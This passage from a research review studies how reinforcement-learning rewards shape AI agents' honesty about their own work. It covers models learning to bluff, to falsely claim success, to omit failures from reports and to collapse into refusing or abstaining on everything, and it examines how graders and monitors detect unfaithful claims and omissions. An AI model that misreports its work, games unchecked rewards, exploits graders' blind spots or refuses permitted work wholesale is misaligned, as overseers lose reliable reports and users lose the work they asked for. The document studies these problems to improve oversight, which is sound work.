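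Bottman and Oblomkov also used logic puzzles and grade-school maths problems. They define collapse as giving an honest verdict on at most 20% of the items where the model could bluff. Across seven combinations of task and starting model, no run with a ratio above 1 ended in collapse, so simply comparing the payoffs is a useful first check on a reward.

### Why honesty can fall before it rises

At a ratio of 1.25, where honesty should have survived, the share of buggy functions that Qwen called buggy fell from 66% to 0% by step 30 and recovered only to 39% by step 100. The drop was caused by the correct functions that made up the other half of the training set. Training pushed Qwen to call those functions correct, and because Qwen couldn't yet distinguish the two kinds well, it also became more likely to call buggy functions correct.

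Bottman and Oblomkov add a correction term for this effect, κ (kappa, unrelated to the measure of agreement between graders). A training step makes the model more honest about buggy functions if

p × r ÷ b > 1 + κ, where κ = s × (W_correct × c) ÷ (W_buggy × b)

Each W is the sum of h(1 − h) over all functions of one kind, where h is the probability that the model calls a function buggy. A function adds 1/4 when h is 1/2 and nothing when h is 0 or 1, so W is larger when more of the model's verdicts are uncertain. The exact version of the condition uses the same weights, h(1 − h), to average the success rate p. On a correct function, the wrong verdict earns c less than the right one, and in this task c equals b. The coupling s measures how strongly an update on a correct function changes the verdict on buggy ones, compared with an update on another buggy function.

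Before training, Qwen's W_correct/W_buggy was 1.04 and its s was 0.89, so κ was about 0.92. In terms of the plain success rate used in the table, honesty should rise from the first step only if pr/b is above about 2.1. Below that, honesty falls until the model has settled its verdicts on the correct functions. Then κ shrinks towards zero and the simple threshold of 1 applies.

To test this explanation, Bottman and Oblomkov trained Qwen only on buggy functions, at the same ratio of 1.25. By step 10 it called 92% of the held-out buggy functions buggy, compared with 26% when the training set included correct functions. But by step 30 it also called every correct function buggy, because that verdict was never wrong in training.

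The spillover also works in the other direction. If the reward for exposing a bug is too large, the pressure towards answering "buggy" outweighs the opposing pressure from the correct functions, and the model starts to reject sound code. Bottman and Oblomkov used the measured couplings to predict a ceiling at a ratio of about 2.2. The runs at 2 and 3 fit this prediction but are too far apart to locate the ceiling precisely.

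### When practice can rescue honesty

The success rate p also changes during training. Bottman and Oblomkov studied this with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on puzzles in Datalog, a simple rule language. The model must decide whether a goal follows from a set of facts and rules. Claiming that it follows earns b even without a valid proof. To show that it doesn't follow, the model must list everything that does, and it earns r only if the list passes a program's check.

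The comparison for this checked reward was a lottery that gave r for such lists at random, valid or not, with probability equal to the model's initial success rate. Both rewards gave the same amount on average at the start, but only the checked reward's average rose as the model improved.

At a starting ratio of 0.95, all four checked runs first fell to between 6% and 48% honest, then recovered to between 68% and 85% by step 160. All four lottery runs ended at 1% or less. The checked models' success rate rose from 77% to about 86%, which lifted their ratio above 1 before they stopped making honest attempts. The race in the paper's title is between the model's honest attempts becoming good enough and bluffing replacing them. Across nine matched pairs of runs that started below the threshold, five checked runs and no lottery runs ended at least 60% honest.

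Practice doesn't help much if the starting ratio is too low. At a ratio of 0.80, every checked run collapsed, and at 0.93, one of two recovered. The outcome near the threshold depends partly on luck, so a single successful run is weak evidence that a reward is safe.

The race suggests a schedule that Bottman and Oblomkov call "generous, then cut". The developer first trains with a high, checked reward for the honest verdict. Once the model succeeds often enough to keep the ratio above 1 at a lower reward, the developer cuts the reward to that level. In one run, the model trained for 100 steps at a ratio of 3, then for another 100 at a reward that would have given the original model a ratio of 0.95. It stayed between 89% and 99% honest after the cut.

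A further experiment tested the idea on harder puzzles, with a generous phase that rewarded only valid proofs and lists. All three runs then stayed at least 67% honest for 160 steps. Three runs at the same reward level but without the generous phase fell to between 4% and 15% honest and ended between 20% and 47%. All three successful runs started from the same trained model, so they don't show how reliable the generous phase is.

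The collapsed models had changed what they reported, but they could apparently still tell whether a puzzle's goal followed. Before training, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a simple classifier to the model's internal activations to predict this. They then applied it unchanged to ten models that had collapsed on the easier puzzles. In 92% to 99% of random pairs, it still scored a goal that followed higher than one that didn't.

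None of these runs divided advantages by the standard deviation. For the easier puzzles, Bottman and Oblomkov calculate that doing so would lower the threshold from a ratio of 1 to about 0.77. If every attempt in a group works and r is only slightly above b, the rewards barely differ, but division turns that small difference into a strong push towards honesty. Division can therefore magnify a small reward as well as blunt a large penalty. They didn't test this prediction in training.

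### From program verdicts to agents' reports

In an agent's report, the bluff corresponds to saying "it works" when the grader cannot check. The honest verdict corresponds to admitting a failure and giving evidence, such as an input that crashes the new code. Here b is the reward for an unchecked success claim, r is the reward for a confirmed admission, and p is the share of admissions that the grader can confirm.

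If the analogy holds, an agent trained on many tasks it completes may first learn to claim success more often on all tasks, including those it fails. A developer who evaluates the agent only during this early period could wrongly abandon a reward that would have worked. The ceiling suggests that too large a reward for admissions will instead make the agent underclaim success on sound work. This can also happen early. At a ratio of 3, the share of correct functions that the model called correct fell to 13% for Qwen and 30% for Phi within 40 steps, then partly recovered. The developer therefore needs to track how often the agent correctly reports success as well as how often it admits failure.

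The lottery shows the risk of giving every expression of doubt the same reward. If training rewards "this may not work" without checking whether anything failed, the agent has no reason to get better at finding failures.

The analogy is imperfect because the models in these experiments judged someone else's program and couldn't fix it. An agent can often finish the job, so it can succeed, falsely claim success, or admit failure. A large reward for admitting failure can therefore discourage effort, which isn't a problem in the coding task.

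Many admissions are also much easier than finding a counterexample. An agent whose test log shows three failures only has to report them, so p starts close to 1 and has little room to improve. The race is more relevant to a bug that no existing test covers.

A bluff in the coding task is also never caught. A grader that sometimes catches false success claims lowers their average payoff, which corresponds to b. For example, with a 50% detection rate and a penalty of 0.5, a false claim that earns 1 when undetected earns 0.25 on average. Finally, the model must choose between two verdicts, while an agent writing a report can omit the failure. Bottman and Oblomkov describe larger models and open-ended tasks as untested.

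### When penalties teach a model to give up

A heavy penalty for errors can also push a model past honesty into reporting ignorance all the time. In the abstention scheme of Che and colleagues, a wrong answer costs λ and "I don't know" earns 0. A model that maximised its average reward would answer the questions it knows and abstain on the rest. They show that training can instead drive the model to abstain on nearly everything, if three conditions hold:

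- Answering every question loses points on average, which happens when the model's average accuracy is below λ/(1 + λ).
- The model decides whether to answer through a signal that all questions share and that has a limited range.
- Abstaining is an action that the model can choose during training.

Suppose the penalty for a wrong answer, λ, is 4.5 and the model is right 70% of the time overall. Answering every question then earns an average of 0.7 − 0.3 × 4.5, or −0.65 per question. The quickest way to stop the losses is to answer less often in general. Because the questions share a training signal, the model also stops answering questions it would have got right.

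Once the model rarely answers, it has trouble recovering. Training pushes on its tendency to answer with a strength proportional to P(1 − P), where P is the probability of answering. This factor is 0.25 when P is 50%, but about 0.0001 when P is 0.01%. Developers usually also penalise the model for moving away from its original behaviour, but in the usual form of this penalty, the pull back towards that behaviour contains the same factor, so it fades too.

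The training curve can hide the problem because the average reward rises from negative to zero when a model that was losing points stops answering.

Che and colleagues found that penalties on hard trivia questions made a model stop answering easy ones. They trained the whole of Qwen2.5-1.5B with undivided advantages and tested it on 500 held-out questions of a kind that it answered well. In all three runs, its median probability of answering these questions fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps, although it was still right 94% to 97% of the time when forced to answer. In a comparison run for each, they removed the reward signal from the questions the model answered badly, and the median stayed at 1.000.

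A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten steps. It stayed collapsed for about 6,000 steps, then recovered to a median probability of 1.0 but an average of only 0.65. A developer with a normal training budget might well stop training before the recovery.

These experiments used questions that Che and colleagues chose so that answering everything would lose points. Two other training methods, TruthRL and TIAR, also used a three-level reward and reduced false answers without runaway refusal. Che and colleagues explain that both methods set λ to 1, so the distortion from dividing by the standard deviation changes nothing. They add that the training questions may have been easy enough for answering everything to gain points on average, and that where it did lose points, a rising reward would not be evidence against a collapse into refusal.

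The second part probably matters most. With λ at 1, a model that answers everything loses points overall only if more than half of its answers are wrong. However, this explanation is a conjecture about other people's training data. The third part is a reason to distrust a reward curve, but it doesn't explain why a model would keep answering.

In their maths experiments, Bottman and Oblomkov trained one model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, with different values of λ. The model was right 70.1% of the time when it answered, so answering every problem should lose points on average once λ exceeds 2.34. After 100 steps with λ at about 0.6 or 1.9, it abstained on at most 3% of held-out problems. With λ at 9.4, it abstained on at least 99% of them in both runs, including every problem it had solved in all eight samples before training.

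At a penalty of 2.9, slightly above the limit, the model still answered 94% of the problems. Its accuracy on the training problems passed the break-even point of 75% within 40 steps. So a penalty that is somewhat too large need not cause a collapse if the model improves quickly enough. Improvement may be easier in arithmetic than in trivia, where the model either remembers the fact or doesn't.

The earlier payoffs for agents' reports can easily meet the first condition. When L is 3, an agent that succeeds on 70% of its tasks earns an average of −0.2 by always claiming success and 0.41 by always reporting failure. A better policy would use the test results to decide what to report, but an agent that hasn't yet learned to do this may gradually learn to report failure every time. A developer can reduce this risk by starting with a smaller penalty or with tasks on which the agent succeeds more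 often.

### Reporting confidence separately

The repair that Che and colleagues propose removes abstention from training. The model answers every question and also gives a probability c that its answer is right. The reward is

α × Y + 1 − (Y − c)²

where Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term rewards accurate confidence. If the model is right 70% of the time on some kind of question, it earns the most by reporting 0.7. The developer applies the threshold after training, for example by showing "I don't know" to the user whenever c is below 0.8.

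The weight α on correctness must be above 1. With α at 0, a model that is right 30% of the time and reports 30% confidence earns 0.79 on average, but it could earn 1 by always answering wrongly and reporting 0% confidence.

In three runs with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the share of questions on which confidence passed the threshold rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. In the single run with the larger model, these figures ended at 98% and 94%. However, the confidence came from a small component that read the model's internal state, so these results don't show that a model would learn to state its confidence accurately in words. The experiments also didn't cover refusals in free text.

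For an agent, the equivalent would be to always do the work, then attach a probability that it succeeded. The developer could display "done" only when that probability is above the user's threshold, so the agent would not need to learn different levels of caution. But readers couldn't learn from a probability alone that the migration failed, so the developer would still need to score the report's account of what went wrong separately.

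### Pairing each penalty with a credit

Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, address another way a penalty can stop an agent from acting. They train agents to follow rules that don't affect whether the task succeeds, such as checking a precondition before making a change. They apply a penalty of λ to the tokens of any action that breaks a rule and give a credit of β for fulfilling one, in addition to the usual reward for completing the task.

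Such a penalty can provide a signal when the task reward provides none. If all eight attempts at a hard task fail, their task rewards are equal and the agent learns nothing about the task from them. But if four of those attempts break a rule, the penalty gives them a lower score than the four that follow it. A score for reports would work the same way, so an agent could learn to report failures accurately on tasks it can't yet do.

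Training with penalties alone can teach an agent to do nothing, because an agent that does nothing breaks no rules. Li and Shi call this the inaction trap. When they trained agents this way, task success fell to zero in every run. They therefore keep the task reward as the main incentive and pair each penalty with a credit for the compliant action. They also start training with a few scripted examples of that action, because a credit can only reinforce something the model tries.

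On system administration and customer service tasks, agents trained with this recipe kept high success rates and followed the rules in nearly every episode, while agents trained on task success alone broke the rules in nearly every episode. On TerminalBench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, Li and Shi trained a 4-billion-parameter model five times with each reward. Harmful actions fell from 3.71 to 0.66 per episode, and productive actions rose from about 4 to about 13.

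The TerminalBench agents completed only about a tenth of their tasks with either reward, so the result doesn't show what happens when a capable agent could gain by breaking a rule. Li and Shi also wrote the rules by hand. They report that the credit makes learning faster and more stable, but their main comparison removes the credit and the scripted examples together, so it doesn't show how much the credit contributed. None of these experiments tested whether agents described their work truthfully.

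Li and Shi normalise the task reward and the rule score separately before adding them, which would help with the first problem in this section. Take the group of eight again, with a task reward of 1 or 0 and a report score of 0 for an accurate report or −L for a false success claim. Normalising each score by its own mean and standard deviation, then adding the results, gives 2.51 for a real success, 0.20 for an admission and −1.87 for a false claim, for any value of L. The gap between success and admission is always 2.31, so a harsh penalty can't remove the incentive to do the task. Changing L would have no effect in this group, so the developer would control the strength of the reporting score through its weight in the sum.

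An agent can most easily avoid a penalty for false claims by leaving the tests out of its report. Pairing the penalty with a credit for correctly stating whether the tests passed or failed would give the agent a reason to mention the result. The credit should be the same in both cases, so that the agent doesn't gain by breaking a test and reporting the failure.

Li and Shi advise developers to penalise harmful actions and never the absence of progress, because an agent can avoid a penalty for unproductive steps by taking no steps. That reason doesn't apply to omitted failures, because an agent can't avoid a penalty for an omission by writing less. But Li and Shi also require that a program can verify each violation, which is much harder for a failure missing from a report than for a command in a log.

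## Why do graders miss what a report leaves out?

A grader can check the claim "all tests pass" against the last test run in the trajectory. Checking Report A for missing failures is harder, because nothing in the report points to the broken migration. The grader has to notice the error among dozens of steps, decide that the reader needed to know about it, and confirm that the report doesn't mention it. If the grader gets any of these wrong, it will treat the report as complete.

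### How well graders check stated claims

Graders can now check stated claims quite accurately. Yang and colleagues tested an automatic detector, FaithDetector, on 2,356 claims from everyday coding sessions. It uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to extract the claims in a report, compare each one with the agent's trajectory up to that point, and return a verdict with evidence. Its instructions draw on the kinds of false claims found in users' disputes with agents, such as a test result from an older version of the work. The baseline gave the same model the same report and trajectory, with only a one-line request to find any unfaithful claims.

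| | FaithDetector | Unguided baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims flagged (recall) | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| Flags that were correct (precision) | 90.93% | 78.75% |
| Faithful claims wrongly flagged | 2.24% | 4.17% |
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |

An F1 score combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so it is high only when both are high. Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for finding the unfaithful claims and one for finding the faithful ones. The two count equally, so a detector can't score well by doing well only on the larger class. A detector that never flagged anything would be right on roughly 80% of these claims, but its macro-F1 would be only 44%.

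FaithDetector's lead of about 13 points comes mostly from catching more unfaithful claims. In one report, an agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", but the page loaded more entries only when the user clicked a button. FaithDetector flagged this claim, which the baseline had missed. The two methods differ in several ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the list of known error types.

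FaithDetector's errors add up over a whole report. If they were independent, it would wrongly flag at least one claim in about 13% of fully accurate reports with six claims.

None of these figures covers omissions, because both the human annotations and FaithDetector start from claims in the report. In Report A, FaithDetector could flag "all tests pass" but would have no claim about the migration to check. A sweeping claim can make an omission detectable. If Report A ended with "everything you asked for is done", the failed migration would contradict that claim. But an agent that loses reward for sweeping claims can stop making them and list only what worked.

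### Finding missing text with both versions available

In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) measured how well language models notice missing text. They gave each model a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines deleted, then asked it to list the missing lines. The documents were poems, sequences of numbers, and code changes from GitHub. A simple program could solve the task by comparing the two texts. The best of 14 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash with extra reasoning, had an average F1 of 71.2%, and no model exceeded 40.0% on code changes.

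To test whether the deletions made the task hard, Fu and colleagues instead inserted lines from Harry Potter into the poems and code changes and asked three models to find them. The models scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on code. When the same models had to find deleted lines, they scored 30.2% to 73.5% on poems and 29.0% to 35.7% on code.

Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism that lets a language model draw on information from other positions in its input. An inserted line occupies positions that the model can attend to, but a deleted line doesn't. When they put a "missing line" marker in each gap, the average score of Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from 66.9% to 83.3%, and the two other models they tested improved by similar or larger amounts. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, since marking every gap would help a human reader too. A grader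 can't use such markers, because it would need to know where the omissions were to place them.

The models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, especially in the poems and number sequences. This suggests that a grader may have trouble finding one omitted failure in a long record.

Later models have improved, though not evenly. *Croissant Tasks* (2026), which proposes a standard format for describing evaluations, includes a rerun of AbsenceBench with Claude 4 Sonnet. The rerun used two versions of the evaluation code, one produced directly from Fu and colleagues' paper and the other from a structured description of it.

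| F1 score | Poems | Number sequences | Code changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extra reasoning | 72.7% | 96.0% | 40.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, code directly from the paper | 98.6% | 100% | 44.7% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, code from the structured description | 98.6% | 100% | 23.4% |

The newer model scored almost perfectly on the poems and number sequences but still did poorly on code, where scores depended more on which evaluation code was used than on which model was tested. In June 2026, the AbsenceBench website, *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, still listed official scores for only the original 14 models.

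Even a perfect score on AbsenceBench wouldn't show that a model can catch the omissions that matter in agents' reports. AbsenceBench gives the model the full text and tests whether it can identify deleted lines, all of which count. A report is supposed to leave out nearly everything in the trajectory, so the grader must also work out which omissions matter.

When no complete version is available, a more capable grader may suggest more additions without being better at detecting omissions. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) describes tests in which language models reviewed answer keys, such as lists of acceptable synonyms, that had either a wrong entry or missing ones. Models with 7 to 14 billion parameters caught wrong entries six to seven times as often as missing ones, while a frontier model caught them only about 1.5 times as often. But the frontier model also proposed additions to keys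 that were already complete, and after accounting for these false alarms, its detection of missing entries was no better than chance. A grader's detection rate for omissions therefore means little without its false alarm rate.

### One missing fact in a clinical note

Fox and colleagues studied a task much closer to grading an agent's report. AI scribes draft clinical notes from medical consultations, and a grader reads the transcript and the note to look for problems. The transcript corresponds to the agent's trajectory, and the note corresponds to its report.

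Fox and colleagues extracted a list of facts from each transcript and used it to repair a note until it was complete. They made 500 pairs, each with a complete note and a copy containing one planted error. In 298 pairs, the copy omits the main statement of a fact, such as a drug allergy, and in 202 it contains an added or altered statement. They used 495 pairs to evaluate graders.

The eight grader designs cover every combination of three choices. The grader checks either only whether the note is accurate or also whether it leaves out anything important. It either answers yes or no or gives a score from 0 to 10. It answers either once or eight times, with the answers combined.

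For each design, Fox and colleagues measured paired discrimination, the share of pairs in which the grader scores the flawed note below the complete one, with ties counting as half. Guessing would give 0.50. The eight designs scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions.

In everyday use, a grader sees one note and has no complete copy to compare it with. The design with the best paired score flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the complete notes, a difference that could be due to chance. A yes-or-no design caught 42.3% of the omissions but also flagged 32.1% of the complete notes.

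The usual remedies mostly made the graders more or less suspicious of every note:

- **Rewording.** One grader's prompt, taken from a working product, said that omissions were not errors. Deleting that line slightly lowered its paired score on omissions, from 0.518 to 0.505. Adding an instruction to report omissions raised the score to 0.556 without more false alarms, but the grader still flagged 12.1% of complete notes.
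- **Voting.** Combining eight answers raised the best design's paired score on omissions from 0.585 to 0.634, but its flags on single notes remained no better than noise.
- **Prompt optimisation.** A program repeatedly rewrote the prompt in response to the grader's mistakes and kept the versions that scored better. On consultations that the program had not used, the best rewrite of the leading design improved the paired score by only 0.004.

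The near-total failure on single notes depends partly on the model. When Fox and colleagues used a Gemini model for one of the designs, it caught about 20% of omissions, with a false alarm rate between 0.9% and 3.6%. This model could also reason before answering, unlike the main graders. The gap between omissions and other errors still remained.

A study of AI-drafted patient messages suggests that human reviewers don't share this gap, although the task was different, so the comparison is loose. Fox and colleagues report that the physicians in the study caught only roughly a quarter to a third of both the omissions and the factual errors.

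### Listing the facts, then checking each one

Fox and colleagues found two ways to improve the detection of omissions. Both replaced the question "Is anything missing?" with a series of questions about specific facts.

The first is a pipeline. A language model lists the important facts in the transcript, about 39 on average, without seeing the note. Another step removes weak or duplicate entries and rates each remaining fact by how serious it would be to omit it. The grader then checks whether each fact is in the note. The pipeline flags the note if any critical fact is missing.

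The second puts the whole procedure into a single prompt, which tells the grader to list the transcript's facts and then look for each one in the report. The prompt came from an early round of the prompt optimisation and performed poorly at first because the graders had to answer within 1,024 tokens, without reasoning first. When Fox and colleagues raised the limit to 12,000 tokens and allowed extensive reasoning, the same prompt became their best detector.

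| Grader | Paired score, added or altered content | Paired score, omissions | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only, yes or no, asked once | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Accuracy and completeness, yes or no, eight answers | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Accuracy and completeness, 0 to 10, eight answers | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |
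| Pipeline | 0.661 | 0.795 | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Single prompt with room to reason | 0.978 | 0.670 | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The single prompt caught significantly more omissions and cost about a tenth as much per note ($0.046 compared with $0.45). The pipeline raised fewer false alarms and named the missing fact each time, whereas the single prompt returned only a score. Both did better on critical facts, with the pipeline catching 39.7% of those omissions and the single prompt 58.9%. The single prompt still missed almost two-thirds of all the notes with an omission.

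The table also shows why a grader that looks for omissions can't replace one that checks claims. The pipeline is the worst of the five at detecting added or altered content, because inventing something doesn't remove any real fact from the note.

Giving the grader a list of facts accounts for only part of the improvement. On a held-out set of 151 pairs, an ordinary grader scored 0.570 on omissions. When Fox and colleagues added the list to its prompt but asked for one overall score, it reached 0.634. A simpler version of the pipeline, which gave a separate verdict on every fact, reached 0.786. More reasoning raised the ordinary grader's score to 0.670 without the list and 0.699 with it, so it didn't fully make up for the missing verdicts.

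The way the pipeline combines the verdicts also affects how many omissions it catches. Complete notes covered 95.3% of the listed facts on average, and notes with an omission covered 92.9%, because one missing fact among about 38 barely changes the share. In the same held-out set, a threshold on that share caught 7.6% of the omissions, while the rule about critical facts caught 20.6% from the same verdicts, both with a false alarm rate of 2.1%. Similarly, one false "all tests pass" among many true details barely changes the share of details that are true.

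Grading facts by severity keeps the rule usable. When Fox and colleagues extended the rule to less serious facts, detection rose to 59.0%, but the pipeline also flagged 35.7% of complete notes, because good notes routinely leave such facts out.

One could object that the pipeline resembles the way Fox and colleagues built the benchmark, since both start with a list of facts from the transcript. They tested a deliberately simple alternative that extracted the facts with different prompts and a different model. Its measure of how many facts the note covered scored 0.801 on the held-out omissions, so the result doesn't depend on one set of prompts or one extraction model. This only partly answers the objection, because the benchmark still defines an omission as the loss of a fact from such a list.

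### Facts that survive elsewhere in the note

Both methods fail when a fact missing from one section of the note still appears in another. For example, an edited note may lack a finding in the physical examination section but still cite it in the doctor's conclusions. Of the 57 such notes in the evaluation, the pipeline flagged none and the single prompt flagged four (7.0%), about the same rate at which it wrongly flagged complete notes. When the fact was gone from the whole note, the single prompt caught 53.3% of the omissions.

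Both methods rely on asking whether the note contains the finding, and because of the repetition, the correct answer is yes. The question doesn't cover whether the finding appears where a reader would look for it. In 55 of the 61 such pairs in the full collection, the surviving mention was under a different heading.

Perhaps these notes shouldn't count as having an omission, since a doctor who reads to the end will often find the fact. In 37 of the 61 pairs, it was still in the assessment and plan, a prominent part of a note. A doctor who checks only the examination section could still miss it. Fox and colleagues suggest checking coverage section by section, but they haven't tested this.

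An agent's report can mention a failure and still hide it. Suppose the report opens with "The date bug is fixed and the database is ready for review", and item 23 in a list of commands reads "ran migration script, exit code 1". A grader that asks whether the report mentions the failed migration would have to say yes, but a busy reader may never reach item 23. For a critical failure, the grader should instead ask whether the opening summary mentions it in terms the reader can understand.

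### Changing the source to test the summary

Another way to test for an omission is to change a fact in the source and measure whether the summary still fits. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, start with a specific fact, such as "nearly three quarters of primary schools performed well", and replace it with a plausible alternative, such as "nearly two thirds". The summary stays the same. A language model then calculates how probable the summary's wording is after each version of the source:

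shift = average log-probability of the summary's tokens given the original source − the same average given the altered source

Replacing a fact in the source should make the summary much less probable if the summary states the original fact, and should barely change its probability if the summary leaves the fact out. The full method averages the change in probability over up to three replacements to reduce the effect of a poorly chosen one.

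Karkehabadi and colleagues tested this on 80 pairs of meeting summaries, in which one summary included the fact and the other omitted it. They measured AUROC, the probability that a random summary with the omission gets a higher omission score than a random summary without it. The method scored 0.764 to 0.825 with four open-weight models. The best method that used only the text scored 0.640, although several of the compared methods were local adaptations, not the original versions.

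The signal depends on the chosen fact. With a single replacement per fact, AUROC was 0.713 to 0.779, and it dropped to between 0.533 and 0.553 when the researchers shuffled the replacements among the examples. But rewording the fact without changing its meaning also shifted the probabilities, and subtracting that effect lowered AUROC to between 0.591 and 0.624. Much of the signal therefore seems to come from wording that the source and the summary share.

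For an agent's report, a grader could change the migration's result in the trajectory from an error to a success. Report B, which describes the error, should then become much less probable, while Report A's probability should hardly change. But someone must first identify the migration failure as the fact to test, so the method replaces only the final check of the report. It also needs a model that reveals token probabilities. Long trajectories are harder to test because the agent may have discussed the error in later messages, which the grader would also have to change. The sources used to test the method were at most 3,500 characters long.

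### Learning what people include

In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) address the earlier problem of deciding what a summary should contain. They learn this from summaries that doctors wrote before language models were widely used. Their data cover 5,000 hospital admissions, with 2.9 million sentences of source notes. GPT-5-mini classified each sentence by whether the doctor's summary stated its content, reflected it indirectly, or left it out. They then trained a smaller model to predict from the whole admission which sentences a doctor would include in some form.

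OmitEHR takes a new admission and a summary written by a language model, and selects the 100 sentences that a doctor would most likely have included. A language model then checks whether the summary covers each one, and OmitEHR presents the uncovered sentences as possible omissions.

Lin and colleagues compared OmitEHR with a method that asked GPT-5-mini to rate the importance of every source sentence. Two doctors reviewed the top ten candidates from each method for 25 admissions without knowing which method had produced them. At least one doctor confirmed an average of 5.64 of OmitEHR's candidates per summary, compared with 3.32 of the other method's. OmitEHR cost $0.03 to $0.13 per summary, about a sixth of what the other method cost.

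So past human choices can be a better guide to importance than a language model's opinion. But more than four of OmitEHR's ten candidates were unconfirmed, even though confirmation required only one doctor's agreement. The review also didn't measure how many omissions both methods missed, or how many candidates OmitEHR would produce for a summary that was already complete. The training labels also contained errors. GPT-5-mini's agreement with two clinicians had kappas of 0.454 and 0.414, compared with 0.647 between the clinicians.

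This approach would need reports by people who reliably disclosed their failures. Agents' own past reports would be poor training data because they so often leave failures out.

### From clinical notes to agents' reports

Fox and colleagues' detection rates don't transfer directly even to ordinary clinical notes. When they applied their methods to 261 notes from commercial scribes, the pipeline flagged 51.7% of the notes with a verified omission and 22.4% of those in which reviewers found no problem. The single prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2%, respectively. Real notes leave out more facts than the benchmark's nearly complete ones, so thresholds based on the benchmark were too strict.

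After Fox and colleagues adjusted its threshold, the single prompt caught 32.2% of omissions with 5.2% false alarms. An ordinary grader caught 29.9% with 9.8% false alarms, so the gap between the two was much smaller than on the benchmark. Some of the false alarms may have been real omissions that the reviewers missed. A developer who grades an agent's reports would similarly have to set the threshold using that agent's reports.

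As a rough guide, the earlier example payoffs imply that a grader is useful in training only if its false alarm rate is below 62.5% of its detection rate. If a developer penalised omissions in the same way, all eight ordinary designs would exceed this limit on the benchmark, with the best at a ratio of 76%. The ratio is 11% for the pipeline and 17% for the single prompt. On the real notes, the ordinary grader's ratio was about 33%, so it might be usable there.

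Agents' trajectories are in some ways easier to check than medical consultations. A failed command often leaves an exit code or an error message, so a program can find it without judging what a patient meant. But many of these errors don't belong in the report. If a test fails at step 12 and passes at step 15 after a fix, the reader usually doesn't need to know. A grader that treated every unreported error as an omission would raise many false alarms, so graders have to check which failures remained at the end.

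Work that the agent never attempted is harder to find because the trajectory may contain no trace of it. If the agent had forgotten the migration, a list of facts from the trajectory would not include it. The grader would have to compare the user's requests with the agent's actions, which is easier when the requests define a complete set of items. In the file reviews of Smyth and colleagues, for example, the judge had a record of the unread files and classified most reports consistently. This result supports asking the judge about a known gap, although consistent answers can still be wrong.

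During training, a developer could also sample several reports on the same finished work and have the grader score them against each other, a comparison that everyday grading lacks. If one report disclosed the failed migration and another left it out, the pair would resemble those in the clinical study. The paired scores in that study were more encouraging than the detection rates on single notes, but real reports would also differ in length, wording and other details, which could obscure the omission.

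None of these experiments planted omissions in agents' reports, so it remains unknown how often graders detect failures that such reports omit. A developer could measure this by taking reports that disclose a known failure, deleting every mention of it, and having the grader assess both versions separately. The test should include failures that left an error in the log, work the agent never attempted, and failures that the report mentions only in an obscure place. A grader could easily do well on the logged errors and still miss the other two kinds.

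## Where can a list of reportable failures come from?

A grader can look for specific failures, such as the failed migration and the three failing tests behind Report A, only if it has a list of them. A developer can build this list from the record of the run or the user's request, by planting faults in the task, or by asking the agent.

### The trajectory and the final state

The easiest list to produce comes from a program that reads the trajectory. It collects every exit code that signals an error, every exception and every failed test, then drops an error if the same step later succeeded. It should also inspect the final state, because a command can exit normally without having the intended effect. In the running example, the program would rerun the 40 tests and check whether the database has its new structure.

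Advani used the final state as ground truth for 9,876 trajectories of customer service agents and found that language model judges systematically missed false successes. A database check doesn't depend on how convincing the agent's last message sounds.

The record has to be complete, though. Some agent programs store subagents' sessions separately, so Smyth and colleagues had to collect those sessions before they could tell which files in a review had gone unread. Otherwise, the list of unread files would have included files that a subagent had opened.

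The program also has to match errors with their repairs, which is harder when the agent changes its approach instead of rerunning the same command. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a system that could help. In this system, a program extracts records from a session, such as a command and its output. A language model then groups the records into steps and adds labelled links between the steps, such as that a test checked a change or that a result supports a claim. A reviewer can follow these links from a claim in the report back to the evidence.

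In one of their two case studies, an agent analysing air quality data ran a script that crashed because an optional software package was missing. The graph linked the crash to the later patches, the successful rerun and a check of the output. A grader could build a failure list by starting from each error instead of each claim, and keeping the errors with no link to a repair.

The second case study shows how the links can reveal how much a check covered. An agent added a function to a software library and tested it, then noticed an unhandled case and added a fix with its own test. The agent's final message reported one passing run, while the graph recorded which behaviour each test covered.

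However, a model infers the links, and Kim and colleagues warn that they can be incomplete, unstable or wrong. A missing link would leave a repaired error on the list, and a mistaken one could remove a real failure. The two case studies also don't show what share of failures the system would find.

### The request, split into requirements

The log shows no error for a migration that the agent forgot, so a grader also needs a list of what the user asked for.

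Agents often leave work unfinished without triggering an error. *BABA-Bench* (2026) tests agents on long patient-advocacy cases, each with a set of required outcomes. Of 1,053 incomplete runs, 744 (71%) ended because the agent declared itself finished while required work remained. Two reviewers judged that 717 final summaries clearly claimed completion, and 233 of these (32%) came from runs that missed at least one required outcome.

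Writing requirements by hand for every task is slow. In *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories*, Qin, Yin and Wang (2026) have a language model write them from the task's instructions and official tests. The model doesn't see any trajectory, so it can't fit the list to what an agent did. It must support each item with an exact quotation from the instructions, and a program rejects the item if the quotation isn't there. For 87 tasks, the model wrote 713 items, with a median of 8 per task. The official tests already covered 82.3% of the items, a new program could have checked another 14.9%, and the remaining 2.8% needed a judgement.

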